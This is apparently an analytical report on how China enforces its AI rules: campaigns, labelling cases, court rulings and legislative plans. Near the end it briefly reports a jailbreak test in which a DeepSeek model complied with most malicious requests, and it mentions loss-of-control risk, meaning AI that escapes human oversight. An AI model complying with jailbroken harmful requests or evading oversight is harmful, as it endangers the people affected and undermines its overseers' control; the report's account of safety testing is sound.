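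Recent enforcement fits Zhang's sequence in direction but not, so far, in scale. During the earlier crackdown, the authorities fined Alibaba US$2.8 billion for monopolistic practices and nearly destroyed the for-profit tutoring industry. A summons over labels is much milder, and the CAC went on accepting new AI services in large numbers. A simpler explanation for the timing is that the Labelling Measures and the companion rules had only recently taken effect, so officials had new duties to enforce.

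Zhang's sequence is hard to test because it has no timetable. Lenient enforcement fits the first phase, harsh enforcement the second and a retreat the third. The sequence would gain much more support if agencies with little previous role in AI began competing to punish AI companies, as agencies did with internet platforms after Ant's listing collapsed.

### Weak law as another explanation

Officials might also be lenient because their legal powers are weak and unclear. The Interim Measures are only ministry-level rules, which cannot create heavy penalties. Each of the seven bodies that issued them must supervise generative AI in its own field, although Zhang notes that Chinese agencies' duties often overlap and lead to conflict. The Measures also leave liability vague. They prohibit providers from infringing intellectual property when training a model, but don't define infringement. These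 limits give officials good reason to settle for a correction order, regardless of the leadership's views on growth.

Some Chinese scholars want a comprehensive AI law. In August 2023 a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a Model AI Law, an unofficial draft that would create a national AI office and require permits only for AI on a list of higher-risk uses. The draft directly addresses the problems of rank and overlap. In 2026 scholars at Nanjing University produced the third proposal of this kind.

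Supporters of narrow rules argue that officials can write and revise them quickly. Legal 500 calls this the "small-incision" approach and says it lets regulation evolve with the technology. Wu Zeng, a vice-minister of justice, also endorsed small and fast legislation at a May 2026 press conference that Huanqiu reported. Many supporters worry about holding the industry back. Zhang Linghan, a leading Chinese scholar of AI law, put the phrase "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security" in the title of a 2023 analysis that welcomed the final Interim Measures. But quick, narrow rules leave the small penalties and much of the uncertainty about liability in place.

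Reports conflict on whether the legislature currently plans to pass an AI law. The cabinet promised in May 2026 to speed one up, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026), and Wu made the same promise. However, the cabinet does not set the legislature's timetable. The legislature's *2026 Legislative Plan*, as revised on 20 April, lists 34 bills for review during the year, none of which is an AI law. The plan places legislation on the "healthy development" of AI further down, among projects for continued research and drafting, which the legislature will schedule for review "depending on circumstances".

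An AI law is on the plan, but only as a preparatory project. DigiChina reported in 2023 that the cabinet had announced work on such a law, so it has been in preparation for more than three years. Singer and Sheehan link the earlier delay to the push for growth. Xu Anbiao, a member of the legislature's Standing Committee, gave the Global Times (2026) a different reason, calling AI legislation a global problem because lawmakers must balance regulating the technology against supporting it.

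## The case that enforcement is selective

While China prepares a general AI law, the CAC does much of its visible enforcement in intermittent campaigns. People who call enforcement selective say that what happens after a breach depends on whether a campaign is running and whether the subject is sensitive.

### How a Qinglang campaign runs

The CAC opens a campaign with a notice listing the problems it wants fixed. Provincial offices then call in the platforms in their area. In May 2026 the Shanghai office met with 17 platforms, including AI platforms, shopping sites, app stores and open-source communities, and urged them to review and correct themselves, according to MLex's *Shanghai tightens oversight of AI platforms in national crackdown* (2026).

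Officials also run their own checks. Guangdong's office combined automated scans, manual review, site visits and summonses, while Jiangsu's opened a channel for tip-offs, according to 新华网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), a notice on the Xinhua news agency's Chinese site. At the end of a phase, the CAC publishes totals and describes what large platforms have improved, so companies do much of the enforcement work themselves.

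### What the algorithm campaign changed

The Algorithm Provisions had been in force for more than two and a half years when the CAC and three other agencies launched a campaign on recommendation algorithms in November 2024. It ran until 14 February 2025. Cai Ming (2025), a lawyer at the firm Guantao, lists five targets: feeds that show people more and more of the same, manipulated trending lists, harm to gig workers, price discrimination against existing customers, and neglect of users' interests. The agencies gave companies a detailed checklist for inspecting their own algorithms. Digital Policy Alert's *Announced CAC special action of clear and bright governance* also lists better services for children and the elderly as an aim.

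The large platforms did respond on user control. They gave users more choice over what they see, made recommendations more varied and explained their algorithms better, according to a September 2026 editorial in the business outlet Yicai. Huanqiu reported that Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, explained its algorithm publicly for the first time in April 2025, and that Weibo began adding short explanations to its trending topics. Meituan promised to start phasing out pay deductions for late deliveries by the end of 2025.

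The work on gig workers' conditions continued after the campaign. In September 2026 Zhao Shitang, a deputy head of the Party's Central Social Work Department, said that officials had examined the algorithms of eight major platforms in 2025 and had since expanded the programme to 25 platforms. He claimed that problems with unreasonable dispatching and opaque pay rules had eased (Science and Technology Daily, 2026). In some places, the delivery clock now stops while a courier waits at a red light. Zhao was describing his own department's programme and gave no figures for pay or accidents.

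Progress on pricing is harder to find. On 1 December, Yang Dong conceded in the Party journal Qiushi (*促进网络平台健康规范发展*, 2026) that price discrimination and opaque algorithms still occur, and called online disorder stubborn and recurrent. The CAC had reached a similar conclusion in May, when it reviewed a new list of banned algorithm practices for delivery, ride-hailing, travel and similar services. According to Yicai, the CAC found that some platforms corrected only selected faults or refused to change until their competitors did, and that algorithm governance had fallen into a cycle of penalty, relapse and another penalty. This is unusually good evidence that enforcement is selective because it comes from the regulator.

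The state does police the platforms' economic conduct, however. In April 2026 the market regulator fined seven e-commerce platforms 3.6 billion yuan over food safety, according to CMS's *China regulatory update*. In July it fined the travel company Trip.com 5.179 billion yuan for abusing its dominant position, and in September its Beijing branch opened investigations into four travel platforms over high commissions and opaque algorithms. Counting only penalties under the CAC's AI rules therefore underestimates how hard China regulates these companies. But these cases rest on other laws, and they do not show that a shopper or courier can rely on the protections in the Algorithm Provisions.

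The duty to promote mainstream values produced more measurable results. Weibo's chief executive, Wang Gaofei, told a CAC-run event in March 2025 that the number of media-hosted topics in its trending top ten had grown by 90 percent in the second half of 2024. Huanqiu reported that media organisations were the source of 96 percent of that year's trending items on social and current affairs. Wang had reason to impress the regulator, but no platform seems to have offered comparable figures on fair pricing.

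### The 2026 campaign on AI misuse

The campaign that began in April 2026 dealt first with how companies run their AI services and then with how people use those services. The CAC's July figures cover the first phase. The second set of figures comes from Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026).

| | Reported on 6 July | Reported on 2 September |
|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Unfiled models, weak content filters, poisoned training data, missing labels | False information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation, harm to minors |
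| Items removed | Over 6 million | Over 5.61 million |
| Accounts acted against | Over 26,000 | Over 49,000 |
| Products acted against | Over 14,000 websites, apps, AI agents and other products | Over 2,400 websites and apps |

The September count of removed items is lower than July's, so it presumably covers only the second phase. Neither announcement breaks the totals down by type of breach, so there is no way to tell how many of the 14,000 products lacked a filing, or how many were taken offline rather than just ordered to make corrections.

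The CAC says the campaign also led companies to change their systems. Douyin, Weibo and other platforms expanded the databases they use to recognise manipulated faces and cloned voices. Phone makers' app stores rechecked apps they had already listed.

Filing and labelling were among the first phase's main targets, which counts against the view that the CAC cares only about forbidden speech. Enforcement also continues between campaigns. On 12 February 2026, two months before this campaign began, the CAC closed several investigations into platforms that had carried unlabelled AI content, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration published batch of typical cases*. Li's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* describes how, in mid-2025, the Shanghai office suspended some generative AI services that had skipped their security assessments and produced pornography and other illegal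 content.

### Penalties without published amounts

On 28 April 2026 the CAC publicly named three ByteDance products that had failed to label AI content effectively: the video editor Jianying, the companion app Maoxiang and the image and video generator Jimeng. Jiang (2026) reports in *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* that local offices summoned the operators, ordered corrections, issued warnings and imposed "strict penalties" on the staff responsible. The CAC did not specify the penalties or mention a fine on the company. According to TechNode, an official said there was no room for compromise.

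Trivium China's *CAC names and shames ByteDance over AI labeling* (2026) describes the CAC's action against ByteDance as naming and shaming. Publicity was probably the main harm to a company of ByteDance's size, although the CAC could have escalated if ByteDance had ignored it.

The ten cases that the CAC published on 15 September 2026 include smaller firms, though it did not name any of the companies. Two of the cases concern AI. A Sichuan firm ran a mini-program, a small app inside WeChat, that offered AI chat and image generation. The app lacked visible labels, hidden labels in the metadata and a security assessment, and the authorities ordered it offline. A Jiangsu firm ran two websites that passed users' questions to several companies' models through their APIs, also without a security assessment. The authorities warned the firm, ordered it to make corrections and had the people responsible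 dealt with strictly.

In *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases*, HexCode (2026) draws practical lessons from both. Firms that write "AI-generated" on the screen also have to check the metadata and any files that users export, and firms that only resell access to other companies' models may still need an assessment of their own.

The other eight cases concern cybersecurity and personal data. Six of them ended in fines, but the CAC did not publish the amounts. Officials announced no fine in either AI case, though two cases are weak evidence that they treat AI more leniently. The AI rules they cited set no fines of their own, but they also cited the Cybersecurity Law against ByteDance and still announced no fine.

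The Sichuan firm and ByteDance both broke the labelling rules, but the Sichuan firm lost its product, while ByteDance had to correct three products. This difference raises a suspicion that large companies get gentler treatment, but it does not establish it, because the Sichuan firm had also skipped its security assessment and the CAC did not accuse ByteDance of that.

### Labelling in practice

Labelling is the best-documented example of day-to-day enforcement. In *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, Qian (2026) traced labels from AI provider to user almost ten months after the Labelling Measures took effect.

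Providers do label AI-generated content, but commercial interests affect how they do it. ByteDance's Jimeng watermarks output for free users and sells unwatermarked output to subscribers. This can be legal under the exception for users who ask for unlabelled output. The hidden label must stay, but taking a screenshot removes it, and vendors on the shopping site Taobao sell tools that remove the visible label.

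Platforms then have to recognise AI content without a label, which is much harder. Qian cites commercial detectors that scored 91 percent on fully AI-generated images but only 55 percent when AI had altered part of a real one. In early June 2026, after another campaign had begun, she still found many unlabelled videos that were obviously AI-generated on WeChat and Rednote (Xiaohongshu), a lifestyle platform. Platforms also mistakenly flag human work so often that some artists livestream themselves drawing to prove they made it.

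Qian compares the 960,000 items that one CAC campaign cleared in two months with the more than 130 million videos that people upload to the Chinese internet every day. Uploads over 60 days total about 7.8 billion, and the items cleared equal roughly 0.01 percent of that number.

This percentage shows how small a campaign is relative to the Chinese internet, but it doesn't measure the share of violations that officials catch. Calculating that share would require knowing how many unlabelled AI videos there were, which nobody does. Most of the 7.8 billion videos presumably broke no rule. The 960,000 items included other kinds of violation and weren't necessarily all videos. The campaign also apparently took place in spring 2025, before the Labelling Measures applied. Platforms enforce rules themselves, too. Rednote alone handled more than a million cases of AI-related misconduct between January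 and April 2026, including over 800,000 accounts run by AI.

Qian concludes that regulators in practice check whether non-compliance stays within a "tolerable range". They may leave a platform alone while its error rate is acceptable, and they use recurring campaigns to remind everyone that they are watching. This is Qian's interpretation of how officials behave, since no regulator has published such a range and the mandatory labelling standard sets no minimum accuracy for detection. It fits the evidence well, but officials need not be lenient by choice, since even a very strict regulator could not make platforms detect content that the available tools miss.

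Officials also have a lot of discretion because the range is unpublished. A platform cannot know in advance what error rate will lead to a summons, and outsiders cannot check whether two platforms with the same error rate are treated the same.

### Whom the police and courts reach

The CAC mostly pursues companies, and the police mostly pursue people who use those companies' AI tools. In August 2026 the police ministry published 14 cases of online rumours about businesses, several involving AI. One man in Henan used AI to make a fake video of a car crash and posted it on Douyin. Another, in Guangxi, faked a crash involving a particular brand of car, along with footage of a company's head, to attract followers. Most of the people involved received administrative penalties and one faced criminal charges, according to Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors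 targeting businesses* (2026). Shanghai's internet regulator has also published cases of AI-made rumours about companies, according to Bird & Bird's *China TMT*.

These police cases protect companies' reputations, which suggests that the state doesn't use AI rules only to silence political speech. They are also weak evidence that AI providers fear the police. The main exception is Alien Chat, a companion app whose founder faced criminal prosecution over AI-generated pornographic content, according to Yin and colleagues. Prosecution is a far more serious threat to a founder than any fine in the AI rules.

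Courts have dealt with providers more often, usually because another business sued them. Two of the best-known rulings concern Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ordered the operator of an image generator to pay 10,000 yuan after the service produced pictures of the character. The court relied partly on the Interim Measures to decide what care the operator should have taken, and faulted it for lacking a complaints channel, risk warnings and labels. Courts in Hangzhou held a platform liable for 30,000 yuan because it had helped users share add-on models trained to draw Ultraman.

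*AI firms penalized for fake product review scheme* (Jiang, 2026) reports a third ruling against providers, one that has less to do with copyright. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court ordered two generative AI companies to pay a social media platform 100,000 yuan because their service mass-produced fake product recommendations.

Users can be liable too. In March 2026 a Beijing court ruled against a person who had made AI videos claiming that a dead livestreaming host had depended on pills and alcohol to work. The host's agency sued and won an apology and compensation. China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026) reports that the court expected users to verify AI output before publishing it and counted the missing AI label against the defendant.

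Private lawsuits can enforce duties that regulators neglect, at least when a rights holder has the money and motive to sue. AI cases mainly concern intellectual property and personality rights such as reputation and likeness, according to Law.asia's *Shape of China's AI regulations and prospects*. But the awards against providers are tiny, and the Supreme People's Court's fault-based standard requires a person harmed by a chatbot to show what the company did wrong.

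### Is political content treated differently?

Tests of the models suggest that Chinese developers put more effort into political control than into some other kinds of safety. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (2026) asked Chinese and foreign models 145 questions about Chinese politics and found that the Chinese models refused to answer far more often. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested DeepSeek's R1-0528 and American models with plainly malicious requests. When the testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of the requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

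One would expect this difference if companies concentrate on what officials test before launch. But the two studies don't measure the same thing, because only the American testers used a jailbreak. They also ran downloaded copies of DeepSeek's model, which may lack filters that the company's own chatbot has. And the US government is not a neutral judge, because it regards DeepSeek as a rival.

In May 2026 Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that tests frontier models, reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety against loss of control, meaning AI that escapes human oversight, had stagnated. By September, its *AI Safety in China* reported that the Chinese regulator had flagged loss of control and AI-assisted biology as risks. The security standard for filings has no category for loss of control, so a company can pass its filing without showing anything about it.

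Enforcement on labelling and the protection of minors is the strongest evidence against the claim that officials take only politics seriously. The CAC publicly named China's most prominent AI app company over labels. It also made harm to minors a target of the AI campaign's second phase, penalised sites whose AI agents produced sexual content, and launched a separate Qinglang campaign on minors in July 2026. The biggest platforms shut down their AI companions that summer. None of these actions concerned criticism of the Party, though labels also help the state control false news.

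The visibility of violations may explain the pattern better than politics does. An inspector can open an app and see a missing label, a sexual chatbot or a forbidden answer about Tiananmen. But the inspector needs the company's internal data and considerable expertise to prove that a shopping app charges loyal customers more, or that a developer trained a model on pirated books. Couriers' algorithms are a partial exception, because officials pursued them for two years even though the dispatch rules are hidden inside the platforms. Couriers can see every day how the algorithm affects them and complain about it, unlike shoppers who don't know they have overpaid.
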